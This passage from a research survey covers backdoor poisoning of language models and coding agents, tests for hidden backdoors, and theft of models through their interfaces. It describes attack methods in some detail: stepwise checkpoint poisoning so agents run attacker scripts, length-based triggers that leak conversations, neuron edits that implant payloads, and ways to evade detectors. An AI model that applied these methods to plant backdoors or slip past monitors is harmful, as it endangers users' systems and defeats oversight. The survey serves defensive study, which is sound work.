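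The backdoor remained after clean post-training. The figure for the file-path trigger in the 4-billion-parameter model rose from 30.2% before post-training to 92.0% after the first stage, and the other two stages hardly changed it. Hu and colleagues think the model had learned the rule in pretraining but could not yet apply it because it had not seen the conversation format the agent uses. Testing only the pretrained model would have made the backdoor look much weaker than it became.

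### One attempt or thirty-two

Hu and colleagues report pass@32 in the body of their paper and pass@1, the success rate of a single answer, in an appendix. Both columns below show results for declarations after all post-training, averaged over three training runs.

| Model size (weights) | File path, pass@32 | File path, pass@1 | Rare string, pass@32 | Rare string, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
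| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The choice of metric matters most when the backdoor is weak. In the smallest model, the file-path trigger works on about one request in eight by the first measure and about one answer in 140 by the second. In the largest model, the backdoor is alarming by either measure, because half of all single answers contain the attacker's command.

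The argument for pass@32 is that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for an agent with thousands of users, but trying one request 32 times is not the same as trying 32 different requests. If every answer had the same 10.9% chance of success, the earlier formula for pass@k would give a pass@32 of about 97%, but the measured figure for the 1.7-billion-parameter model was 51.9%. Differences between the three training runs explain part of the gap, but the successes must also cluster on certain requests, while others never activate the backdoor in 32 tries. A tester with a fixed budget would learn more from many different requests than from many samples of a few.

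The gap between the two triggers, 92.7% against 10.5%, reflects the requests as well as the triggers. The requests containing a file path were all about setting up software, and the published example asks for a remote set-up script, so a command that downloads and runs a script fits naturally. Hu and colleagues tested the rare string on unrelated tasks and deliberately excluded requests to download or install anything. They checked those tasks with the trigger removed but report no such check for the set-up requests, so it is unclear how often a path with a different company's name would also produce the command.

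### Does the count or the share matter?

Hu and colleagues also ran the attack with only 250 poisoned documents, and it failed every time, at all three sizes. Document length may partly explain the conflict with Souly and colleagues' results. Hu and colleagues' documents averaged about 200 tokens, against 1,680 in the earlier study, so their runs with 2,500 documents are a closer comparison. Those runs succeeded on between 0% and 1.4% of requests by pass@32. The payload was also harder, since the model had to reproduce an exact command and still do so after post-training. The figure of 250 seems specific to attacks that make a model output gibberish, so it is not a reliable general threshold.

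Whether the count or the share decides success for this harder payload is still unclear. In the main experiment all three models read the same amount of text with the same amount of poison, so neither quantity varied. The study did vary both in some smaller experiments, with one training run each. These are the results for the rare string:

| Model size (weights) | Tokens in training | Poisoned documents | Share of tokens | Pass@32 after post-training |
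|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 2,500 | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |

Success rates differed across the three runs with 50,000 documents, though they should have been alike if the count alone decided success. They also did not fall steadily from the smallest of those models to the largest, as they should have if the share decided it. The 20.8% is also higher than the result of any of the three main runs at that size, which had ten times as many poisoned documents and scored between 0.3% and 9.4%. With this much variation, single runs cannot show whether the count or the share decides success.

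For bigger models, it makes a large practical difference whether an attack depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data. If the number matters, an attacker targeting a model trained on 10 trillion tokens would need the same half a million short documents that Hu and colleagues used, which is a lot of work but possible for an organised group with automated tools. If the share matters, the attacker would need to poison 0.1% of the training data, which is 10 billion tokens, or about 50 million such documents. Souly and colleagues conclude from their results that attacks get easier as models grow, because the training set offers more places to plant text while the number of documents needed stays about the same.

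Hu and colleagues also found that larger models were, on average, more vulnerable to the same poison. This held for both triggers, although individual runs overlapped. With the file-path trigger, the highest result at 0.6 billion weights was 30.6%, while the lowest at 1.7 billion was 24.4%. They expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, but their largest model was far smaller, and they acknowledge that they could not afford to check.

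Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend for a different payload. They planted claims that favour one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, in models of 65 million to 1.3 billion weights, and measured how often each model preferred the favoured company. With 0.1% poison, pretraining moved this preference by about 19 percentage points in both the smallest and the largest model. After clean post-training, 7.4 points remained in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest, even though the largest was trained on 20 times as much poison. This makes it hard to defend a simple rule that larger models retain poison better, but it does not refute Hu and colleagues, because this payload has no trigger and these models are tiny.

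On present evidence, a tester should not dismiss poisoning just because the suspect material is a tiny fraction of the training data. Souly and colleagues have shown that this reasoning fails for at least one kind of backdoor. Nobody has measured how many documents a harmful backdoor would need in a frontier model.

### What ordinary tests would have shown

The usual release tests would not have revealed these backdoors. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models of Hu and colleagues averaged 58.5% on a set of standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. After post-training, the poisoned models chose the right first command in 67.2% of terminal tasks, compared with 64.6% for the clean model. Souly and colleagues compared their German-switching model with the original on eight benchmarks and found no difference larger than one percentage point.

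Clean prompts also revealed little. On 300 ordinary terminal tasks, the fully trained agents never produced the attacker's command. When the trigger was removed from the rare-string tasks, they produced the command in at most 0.06% of answers, and a tester would notice only by looking for that particular command. A developer could run thousands of such prompts, see only normal behaviour, and release the model.

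Even a tester who knew the trigger could pass a poisoned model. The contractor test described at the start allowed up to two payloads in 200 triggered requests. A backdoor that works 1.8% of the time, like the rare string in the 4-billion model, would pass about three times in ten. For a payload that takes over the user's machine, the only sensible limit is zero, and 200 requests are too few. Ruling out a success rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 triggered requests with no payloads.

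Most testers will not know the trigger, and scanners that search for unknown triggers have problems of their own. The file-path result suggests an easier test. A tester can fill the test requests with names that will appear when the agent is in use, such as the customer's real directories, computers and products, run the agent in an isolated environment, and record every attempt to download and run code. This would miss a trigger that is a rare string, but it covers the trigger that worked best in the experiment.

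Hu and colleagues trust controls on the agent's actions more than cleaning the data. Whatever triggers the poisoned behavior, the agent still has to issue a command, and the system around it can block that command or ask a person to approve it first. Before release, the developer can test this control by having a harmless stand-in for the agent issue the same kind of command, without needing to know whether anyone has poisoned the model.

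## Experiments that poison fine-tuning data, and tests for hidden backdoors

Few organisations pretrain their own language model, and many instead fine-tune a finished checkpoint on a few thousand examples and connect it to their tools. An attacker can poison those examples or publish a checkpoint that already has a backdoor. Both attacks avoid the filters on web data that remove much of the poison aimed at pretraining.

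### How many examples an attacker needs

*The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) examines an attack by a contractor who can add examples to a fine-tuning set but has no access to the model or the training process. Each poisoned example is a harmful request ending in an extra trigger word, answered only with "Sure". The set also contains an equal number of other harmful requests without the trigger, each answered with the model's usual refusal, and the rest is ordinary instructions. None of the examples contains a harmful answer. The attacker hopes the model will learn to treat the trigger as permission and, after writing "Sure", supply the harmful answer itself.

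The team varied the number of poisoned examples from 5 to 250 and the size of the fine-tuning set from 1,000 to 10,000. It fine-tuned two of Meta's Llama models, with 1 and 8 billion weights, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. In the Llama models, the attack success rate rose steeply up to about 50 poisoned examples and then levelled off, reaching about 80% at best. Harmful answers were on average about five times as common with the trigger as without it. The point at which the success rate levelled off hardly changed with the size of the set, although 50 examples make up 5% of the smallest set and only 0.5% of the largest. This agrees with Souly and colleagues' finding in pretraining that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, though the sets here differed in size by only a factor of ten.

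GPT-3.5 learned the trigger too, but it tended to write "Sure" and stop. A tester who searched the replies for "Sure" would therefore report an attack success rate near 100% for a model that had given no harmful answers. Tan and colleagues avoided this by having GPT-4o judge whether each reply was unsafe.

They expect content filters to miss the poison because all the answers are harmless, which is true of a filter that reads only the answers. But the requests are openly harmful, and a reviewer who read both would find dozens of dangerous questions answered with "Sure".

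Some poisoned data would pass even that review. Help Net Security's *A nearly undetectable LLM attack needs only a handful of poisoned samples* describes ProAttack, which Zhao Shuai and colleagues at Nanyang Technological University developed against models that sort texts into categories. Every training text keeps its correct label. The attacker changes only the wording of the instruction that accompanies some texts from one category, and the model learns to choose that category whenever that wording appears. Success rates came close to 100% on several benchmarks, in some cases with only six poisoned examples. Training a model to pick one of a few labels is much easier than training it to write a harmful answer, so the figures of six and fifty are not comparable.

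### A trigger made of length

Word order affects meaning, so a language model's computation includes the position of every token. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) used this to build a backdoor that needs no trigger text and makes the model misbehave when its input reaches a certain length.

The attacker supplies some of the fine-tuning data and controls nothing else. The poisoned examples are natural texts of the right length with the attacker's chosen output attached. Wen and colleagues avoided filler and abrupt cuts because the model might have learned to react to those instead. As few as 90 examples created a reliable backdoor in a classification task. The team then altered the positions and the padding of inputs separately and found that the model reacts to the relative positions of the tokens it attends to, so extra padding that it ignores does not set off the backdoor.

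The length condition can take several forms. A threshold trigger activates at or above a minimum length, a band trigger only between two lengths, and an exact trigger only at a single length. An attacker can also combine length with a secret word, so that the payload appears only when the length condition is met and the word is present.

In one version, the backdoored model discloses its system prompt, including instructions that were not in the training data. In another, the model issues a tool call that sends private text to the attacker. Nobody has to submit a trigger, because the backdoor activates once an ordinary conversation reaches a certain length. According to Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see*, the model produced a fake email call containing the conversation history in 75% of trials once the conversation was longer than 700 tokens. Many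 chats reach that length after a few exchanges. Wen and colleagues present this as a proof of concept, and the attack would be less direct in a system that asks the user to confirm every email.

The team tried three existing defences, which either failed or caught the attack by accident. A tester who knows about the attack can simply make the same request at many different lengths and compare the behaviour. How well this works depends on the form of the trigger. Tests at 500, 1,000, 1,500 tokens and so on will cross any threshold shorter than the longest test, but they will miss a band 100 tokens wide about four times in five and will almost never match an exact length.

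### Poisoned checkpoints for coding agents

In November 2026, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warned in *Trained to betray*, a post on Microsoft's security blog, that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. Three of them also worked on *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a detailed experiment with such checkpoints published the same month. In that experiment, the attacker fine-tunes an open-weight model and offers it for download, perhaps claiming that it is better at programming. After that, the attacker has no control over who uses the model or how.

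A coding agent runs inside a harness, a program that passes text to the model, carries out the model's tool calls, and returns the results. Harnesses now describe their tools in standard formats, so a user can swap one model for another. These formats also help attackers, because a correctly formatted malicious call will run in many harnesses.

Syros and colleagues built the backdoor in two stages, fine-tuning on recorded coding sessions and then reinforcement learning. The procedure runs as follows.

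1. In some of the recordings, the attacker inserts the trigger into the result of a tool call, such as the contents of a file, and adds the malicious call to the agent's next turn.
2. The attacker also writes a line of reasoning before the call, in which the model notes the trigger, and another afterwards, in which it notes that the call is done.
3. Unaltered copies of the same recordings go into the training set, so that the model connects the payload with the trigger and not with tool results in general.
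4. The attacker fine-tunes the model on all of this. In the poisoned recordings, only the agent's turns after the trigger count towards the training error.
5. Fine-tuning makes the model worse at programming, so the attacker finishes with a short round of reinforcement learning on coding tasks.

Some payloads end the session, for example by deleting the project's files, which a user would notice at once. With others, the agent fetches and runs the attacker's script but also completes the task it was given. Its final reply mentions only that task, so the user might never notice the script.

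The experiment covered two open-weight models, three harnesses and three payloads that attacked the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the user's system. The highest attack success rate was 96.2%. The attacker could make the backdoor work across harnesses or in only one. Some poisoned models did better than the clean baseline on standard benchmarks, so a customer who chose a checkpoint by its scores might prefer a poisoned one.

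The attack almost never worked without the added reasoning. Because the trigger appears in the model's reasoning just before the malicious call, a monitor that reads this reasoning could stop the call. The monitor would be of little help before release, though, unless the test material happened to contain the trigger.

The backdoor survived the round of reinforcement learning, but the attacker designed that round, could measure the backdoor throughout, and could adjust the rewards to strengthen it. A customer's later training on unrelated data is a separate, harder test of whether the backdoor persists.

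### Editing a few neurons

An attacker who can change a model's weights may not need any training data. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) implanted a backdoor by rewriting fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up a model's layers. Their method, Lazarus, uses neurons in the last of these layers that do almost nothing on ordinary text.

Each neuron n in that layer adds a_n(h) × d_n to the running total from which the model predicts its next token. Here h is the model's internal state at that moment, d_n is a fixed direction that makes some tokens more likely, and

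a_n(h) = silu(g_n · h) × (u_n · h),

where g_n and u_n are the neuron's other weights. The function silu(z) = z/(1 + e^−z) is close to zero when z is strongly negative and close to z when z is large and positive. The first factor therefore acts as a gate. The attacker chooses g_n so that the gate stays shut on normal input and opens at one particular point in the payload when the trigger is present, and chooses d_n so that the neuron then forces the right token. A payload of seven tokens needs about seven neurons, which fire one after another. That is enough for a command that downloads a longer script.

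Zeng and colleagues modified seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer of Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model that NVIDIA trained for terminal work. They fitted the changes on 23 recorded sessions, and the payload appeared in at least 98.8% of test sessions with the trigger and in none without it. The attack worked less often on Alibaba's larger Qwen3.6-27B, succeeding 51% of the time when fitted on 23 sessions and 83.7% when fitted on 2,393.

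This attacker needs access that a contractor who supplies examples does not have. They could get it through a stolen account, a compromised storage system or a dishonest employee, so models that a company develops itself are also at risk.

### Searching for the trigger

The most direct way to find a backdoor is to find the input that activates it, but nobody can try every possible text. Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner (Bullwinkel et al., 2026) instead looks for traces of the poisoned examples that the model may have memorised.

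1. The scanner samples text from the suspect model without giving it a prompt, in the hope that some of the output repeats the poisoned training data.
2. It looks for strings that recur in these samples and treats them as possible triggers.
3. It ranks the candidates by their effect on the probabilities of the model's output and on its attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each earlier token influences the next one.

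*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a backdoor scanner detected 36 of 41 models (87.8%) whose backdoor always produces the same output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. In a harder test on six models that had learned to write insecure code, where the output varies, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of them. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights.

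The detection rate is encouraging, but the false positive rate is still poorly known. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none in a sample of 13. An organisation that screens hundreds of checkpoints would need a much larger clean sample before relying on the finding of zero false positives.

The scanner focuses on fixed triggers and has no formal guarantee. It may miss triggers that depend on context, and backdoors trained to ignore strings similar to the trigger. Many backdoors respond to more than the intended trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted one also produced harmful responses, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. A search can therefore succeed without recovering the exact string. An attacker can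 remove this advantage by adding similar strings with normal answers to the training data.

A trigger based on meaning is even harder to find by sampling. The Harry Potter experiment in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, described earlier, tested this scanner's premise, and sampling alone gave almost no sign of the backdoor. Lazarus should also evade the scanner, because it uses no poisoned training examples for the model to repeat. A list of suspicious strings can't reveal a length trigger either, because the trigger isn't a particular string.

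### Reading internal activations

A tester with access to the weights can also record a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The simplest way to analyze them is with a linear probe. The tester collects activations from two contrasting sets of prompts, finds the direction in which the two sets of activations differ most clearly, and measures how far new activations lie along it.

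*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes of this kind that detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. Their AUROC was above 99%, which means a randomly chosen triggered case scored higher than a randomly chosen normal one more than 99% of the time. Some worked even though the contrasting prompts were generic and did not include the trigger.

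This is a strong result for models with deliberately planted backdoors, but the probe detects only misbehaviour that is about to happen. If no test prompt contains the trigger, the probe has nothing to detect, so a clean result is weak evidence that the model has no backdoor. The method seems better suited to monitoring an agent in use, because the attacker eventually has to supply the trigger.

Activations can also help to explain how a backdoor works. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. It used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from the controls almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Removing certain other features did suppress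 it. A developer who finds a feature that responds to the trigger therefore cannot assume that deleting it will disable the backdoor. Because the triggers were already known, the study provides no evidence that the method can find a hidden one.

### Comparing the model with a trusted one

If the original checkpoint is available, the tester can subtract its weights from the suspect model's. Lazarus makes large changes to a few neurons, whereas legitimate fine-tuning usually makes small changes to many weights. Zeng and colleagues recommend that model hubs make this comparison for every upload with a declared base model.

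The Microsoft researchers also had AI agents build detectors that work without the original weights. One detector flagged 91.4% of the edited test checkpoints and 9.7% of the clean ones. On a hub with 1,000 checkpoints, ten of them edited, it would catch about nine of the edited ones and wrongly flag about 96 clean ones. That may be good enough to choose which models to study more closely, but not to block uploads automatically. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, told Help Net Security that reliable detection requires the unmodified weights (*Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, 2026).

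Kevin Kirkwood, security chief of the software company Exabeam, was more sceptical in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*. He argued that a scanner that catches experimental edits will not necessarily catch an attacker who designs around it.

Work on another detector supports him. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, which proposed the quick check on fine-tuning changes described earlier, also tries to read the trigger itself from the weights without running the model. In two small models, the method's top candidate was one of the trigger's tokens for 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. But when an attacker kept the backdoor out of the layers that the method scans and filled those layers with misleading changes, it recovered the trigger in 0 of 16 cases. When those changes were random noise, the backdoor still worked every time.

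Looking for a few large changes would also be a poor test for Kerkoporta, because the attacker there fine-tunes the model to make it a better programmer, and the malicious changes are mixed in with the useful ones. Comparing models works best when the suspect model is supposed to be an exact copy, since any difference then needs an explanation.

A tester can compare models' behaviour as well as their weights. In the Harry Potter experiment, a behavioural comparison ranked the only related sample second, between two meaningless numeric strings, so a person would still have had to recognise which sample mattered.

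### Tracing the data and the weights

A tester can learn little about who made a model by inspecting the finished version. Provenance records show where the data and weights came from and who has changed them. For a checkpoint, they may include the base model, the fine-tuning data, a digital signature and a hash. A company with a trustworthy hash from the original developer can check whether anyone has altered the file since release, including by a method such as Lazarus.

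*Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, notes that such records improve transparency but do not show that a model behaves safely. In the Kerkoporta scenario, the publisher is the attacker, so the signature would be valid and the hash would match even though the model had a backdoor.

Records of who supplied each example are more useful for a company's own fine-tuning data. If each example is labeled with the contractor's name, the company can look for odd patterns in one person's work, such as dozens of one-word answers. If it stops trusting a contractor, it can remove that person's examples and retrain from the original checkpoint. A company that kept only the combined dataset would have to read through it to find the poisoned examples.

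### Which backdoors escape which tests

The table compares the main cases. The entries for fixed strings and topics are based largely on experiments with detectors, while some of the others are inferred from how the attacks work.

| Backdoor | Most promising test | Tests likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed string, learned from poisoned examples | Searching the model's memorised text for the trigger | Ordinary prompts and benchmarks |
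| Topic or tone of the conversation | Scoring many samples against a second model | Searching for recurring strings |
| Input length | Repeating the same request at many lengths | Any search for suspicious text |
| A few edited neurons | Comparing the weights with the original | Benchmarks, searching for memorised examples |
| Malicious tool call, learned by full fine-tuning | Watching the agent's reasoning and actions on realistic files | Looking for a few large changes in the weights |

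A developer who accepts models from outside therefore needs more than one kind of test. Three scanners that all search for strings would add little protection against a length trigger, however good each was.

### A blind trial of the testers

Researchers who build a backdoor detector usually also build the poisoned models they test it on. They know the triggers and the training recipes, and may adjust the detector until it works on those models. A blind trial measures how well the detector works when the researchers don't have that knowledge.

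One team prepares a mixture of poisoned and clean models, gives each a random label and keeps the key. A second team receives the models, but not the key or the proportion that are poisoned. It fixes its methods and thresholds in advance, then examines each model and submits a verdict. The first team reveals the key only after all the verdicts are in, then counts the hits and the false alarms.

Each poisoned model should have a clean counterpart with the same base, the same recipe and the same data minus the poison. If the first team fine-tunes only the poisoned models, a detector can score perfectly just by identifying which models were fine-tuned. Some clean models should also contain a harmless conditional behaviour, such as replying in German to customers with a certain code, since real products have these too. The learning rates should vary, because an unusual learning rate alone caused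 false alarms in the earlier check on fine-tuning changes.

The number of models determines how much the trial can prove. To establish with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below 5%, the testers must examine 59 clean models with no false alarms. If they also examine 20 poisoned models and detect every one, they can claim a detection rate of at least 86% with the same confidence, but only for attacks like those in the trial. The first team should therefore include several kinds of trigger and report the results for each kind separately. If most triggers are fixed strings, a reader who sees only the average could easily miss that, say, ten length triggers all went undetected.

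*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* took one step in this direction by fixing its rule in writing before creating the trigger designs used to test it. This prevents the researcher from tuning the rule to those triggers, but it does not replace an independent team. The later fall from 14 of 14 to 0 of 16 also suggests adding a second round, in which the first team learns how the detector works and tries to evade it.

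### Whether clean fine-tuning is a cure

A company that cannot find a backdoor may not be able to remove it by training the model further on trusted data. The best-known evidence comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors through fine-tuning and found that they persisted after additional safety training. The command-running backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining also survived clean post-training.

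In MetaBackdoor, substantial retraining on an unrelated task weakened the backdoor but did not remove it. The attack still worked roughly 40% of the time, Help Net Security reports. If each long conversation gave an attacker an independent 40% chance, the chance of at least one success in ten conversations would be more than 99%.

Clean training worked against the German-switching backdoor of Souly and colleagues, but the clean examples contradicted the payload. Unrelated examples do not correct the model in this way, because they lack the trigger and the model's normal behaviour is already right.

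More targeted methods may do better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations during training and trains it to behave well despite the disturbance. In the tested models, this removed backdoors more effectively without knowledge of the trigger. An older method, fine-pruning, deletes neurons that are inactive on clean data and then fine-tunes the model. It seems well suited to Lazarus, which is hidden in such neurons, but Zeng and colleagues caution that this does not show that a given pruning rule would remove the payload. Fine-pruning was also one of four defences that did not consistently stop ProAttack.

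The ProAttack team had more success defending the model during training with low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. With so few weights to adjust, the model learned the task but mostly failed to learn the backdoor. The protection weakened as the team allowed more trainable weights, and the right setting depends on the task. The method protects against poison in the fine-tuning data, but there is no reason to expect it to remove a backdoor already in the original weights.

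A developer who plans to rely on clean retraining can measure its effect by planting harmless backdoors in a spare copy of the model, running the planned training, and then testing the triggers again. The backdoors should include one triggered by length as well as one triggered by a fixed word. The test should run on the final version of the model, because Hu and colleagues saw one backdoor grow stronger during the first stage of clean post-training.

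## Experiments that copy a model through its interface

Anyone with an account can try to copy a model, whereas poisoning one requires access to its training data or weights. The attacker can calculate part of the weights from the scores the model gives to possible next words, or train another model on its answers. The calculation is precise, but so far it has recovered only the last layer, and providers have made it harder. Training on answers works against any model that returns text, and the defences tested so far do little to stop it.

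### Why a model's scores give away its last layer

At each step, a language model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state. Its length, h, is the model's width. The last layer multiplies the hidden state by a matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is a score, or logit, for every possible next token, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

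The vocabulary is much larger than the width h. Meta's LLaMA 7B, for example, calculates 32,000 scores from 4,096 numbers. Every list of scores is a weighted sum of the h columns of W, so all the lists the model can produce lie in a space of at most h dimensions. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck, and *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) notes that it leaks information even about models that outsiders can only query.

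Suppose a model has a vocabulary of five words and a width of two. Its hidden states after prompts A, B and C are (5, 0), (3, 4) and (−3, 4). The weights for "fish" are (1, 1), so its score after prompt B is 1 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 7. The attacker sees only the last three columns of this table.

| Word | Row of W | Score after A | Score after B | Score after C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1, 0 | 5 | 3 | −3 |
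| dog | 0, 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| fish | 1, 1 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| bird | 2, 1 | 10 | 10 | −2 |
| tree | 1, −1 | 5 | −1 | −7 |

The attacker tries to write list C as a × (list A) + b × (list B). The scores for "cat" and "dog" give two equations, 5a + 3b = −3 and 4b = 4, so b = 1 and a = −1.2. The same mixture gives 1, −2 and −7 for the other three words, which match list C. If the width had been three, they would almost certainly not have matched. Every list from further prompts is also a mixture of A and B, so the width must be two.

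Lists A and B also give the attacker the last layer, up to a linear change. Side by side, they equal W multiplied by an unknown 2 × 2 matrix. No query can reveal W exactly, because different models can give identical scores. For example, swapping the two columns of W and also the two numbers in every hidden state leaves every score unchanged.

The three hidden states in the example all have length 5. Similarly, most real models adjust the hidden state to a fixed length just before the last layer. The possible hidden states then lie on a sphere, which the last layer stretches into an ellipsoid. Khilar (2026) explains in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* that fitting the ellipsoid reduces the attacker's uncertainty from any linear change to a rotation or reflection. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) gives a procedure for fitting the ellipsoid from log-probabilities.

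Some commercial interfaces return log-probabilities instead of raw scores. Each is a token's raw score minus a number that is the same for every token, so subtracting one token's log-probability from all the others cancels that number. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) proves that enough of these differences contain all the information in the hidden state.

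### The attack on OpenAI's models

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this argument against commercial models. OpenAI's interface showed log-probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but it also let users raise or lower the scores of up to 300 tokens. The team raised the scores of different tokens in turn to make each one appear in the output, then subtracted the change, until it had the full list of log-probabilities.

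Computers round numbers, so the mixtures never match perfectly on a real model. The team instead measured how much the lists varied in each independent direction and looked for a sudden drop. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the number of substantial directions grew with every query until it reached 2,048. The attack found the width to within one on five of six open models. On the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it reported 757 instead of 768, because that model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

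With OpenAI's approval, the team then recovered the whole last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. The models' widths, previously secret, were 1,024 and 2,048. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the team recovered only the width, for under $200, and estimated that the full layer would cost less than $2,000. The team deleted the data afterwards. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

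The stolen layer is a small part of a model. In LLaMA 7B it has 32,000 × 4,096 weights, about 131 million, or 2% of the total. The model's width may be more useful to a competitor because it is a clue to the overall size, which many companies do not publish.

Adding random noise to the scores protects the layer better than it protects the width. Khilar found that in a toy model with a width of 64, the error in the recovered layer grew in proportion to the noise, but the width was still recoverable when the noise was about as large as the scores.

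The same toy model suggests why nobody has extended the attack to deeper layers. Khilar could change 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one matrix below the last layer without affecting any output. But this was a result of the experiment's design, because Khilar had confined the inputs to 8 of 64 dimensions and they never exercised those weights. Nobody has yet proved that the attack cannot be extended to the deeper layers of a realistic model.

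### Copying abilities by distillation

Distillation gives the attacker a model that behaves like the original, though its weights may differ. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) traces the threat to Tramèr and colleagues, who in 2016 copied simple classifiers by querying online prediction services. By 2020, Krishna and colleagues had copied language models that classified text and answered questions. In 2023, the Stanford Alpaca project fine-tuned an open model with 7 billion weights on 52,000 answers from GPT-3.5 and got an assistant that followed instructions. Early attacks needed millions of queries, according to Zhao and colleagues, and later ones need far fewer because attackers choose their queries better.

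*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares six attacks that copy a model through its interface. In each, the attacker queries the original model and trains a student, usually a smaller open-weight model, on its answers. The attacks differ in how they choose the queries and train the student.

Some attacks use a fixed pool of questions, such as real users' prompts. QEDKS expanded three questions into 498 built from templates and 499 follow-ups to earlier answers. The simplest training method, SeqKD, teaches the student to reproduce the original model's answers. SODA adds a second stage that pairs each answer with the student's own attempt and trains the student to prefer the original model's. The attacker then tests the student on new questions.

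A copy's accuracy is how well it does the task, and its fidelity is how often it agrees with the original, including when the original is wrong. Suppose the original answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. Copy A also answers 80 correctly, but the original got only 70 of those right, and Copy A repeats 4 of the original's wrong answers. Its accuracy is 80% and its fidelity is 74%. Copy B answers 75 correctly, all of which the original also got right, and repeats 19 of the original's 20 wrong answers. Its accuracy is 75% and its fidelity is 94%.

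A competitor who wants a cheap product would prefer copy A, while an attacker who wants to rehearse jailbreaks privately before trying them on the original would prefer copy B. A tester who reports only one of these measures may therefore overlook a copy that is useful for the other purpose.

### What a thousand answers buy

In their comparison, Liu, Zhao and colleagues used a Llama model with 70 billion weights as the original and a Llama model with 8 billion as the student. They measured accuracy as the average over six standard tests, and fidelity as the similarity between the two models' replies to the same prompts, on a scale where identical replies score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. They ran four of the attacks with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries.

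| Attack | Accuracy, 100 queries | 1,000 | 10,000 | Similarity, 100 queries | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.7% | 61.1% | 60.5% | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| Model Leeching | 61.7% | 61.1% | 56.3% | 0.34 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| QEDKS | 59.9% | 59.1% | 57.7% | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| SODA | 60.9% | 61.1% | 61.4% | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.16 |

With 1,000 queries, Model Leeching was as accurate as SeqKD but had much lower fidelity. It keeps only the answer and discards the wording around it, so the student model learns to solve the problem but not to write like the original.

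The flat accuracy figures are harder to interpret. Collecting a hundred times as many answers barely improved any of the attacks and made two of them worse. The student was already a capable assistant, and the published tables don't give its score before training, so readers can't tell from them how much of its ability came from the original. The team also didn't tune the training settings for each budget, which a real attacker would do, so the settings may have been wrong for the largest one. The benchmark is useful for comparing attacks under equal conditions, but it gives little indication of how good a copy a determined attacker could make.

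### Making the answers less useful

A provider can alter its answers so that a model trained on them learns less. Jiang tested nine versions of this defence by training a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on 10,000 answers from one with 14 billion. The attacker was naive and trained on the answers as received. To measure the harm to honest users, Jiang also scored the larger model's altered answers on the same tests. The last column gives the average loss across the three tests.

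| Defence | Copy's maths score | Copy's coding score | Copy's chat score (out of 10) | Loss to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | none |
| Heaviest paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 7.0% |
| 30% deliberately wrong answers | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 9.8% |
| Working removed, final answer kept | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 31.1% |
| Answers cut at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 4.6% |
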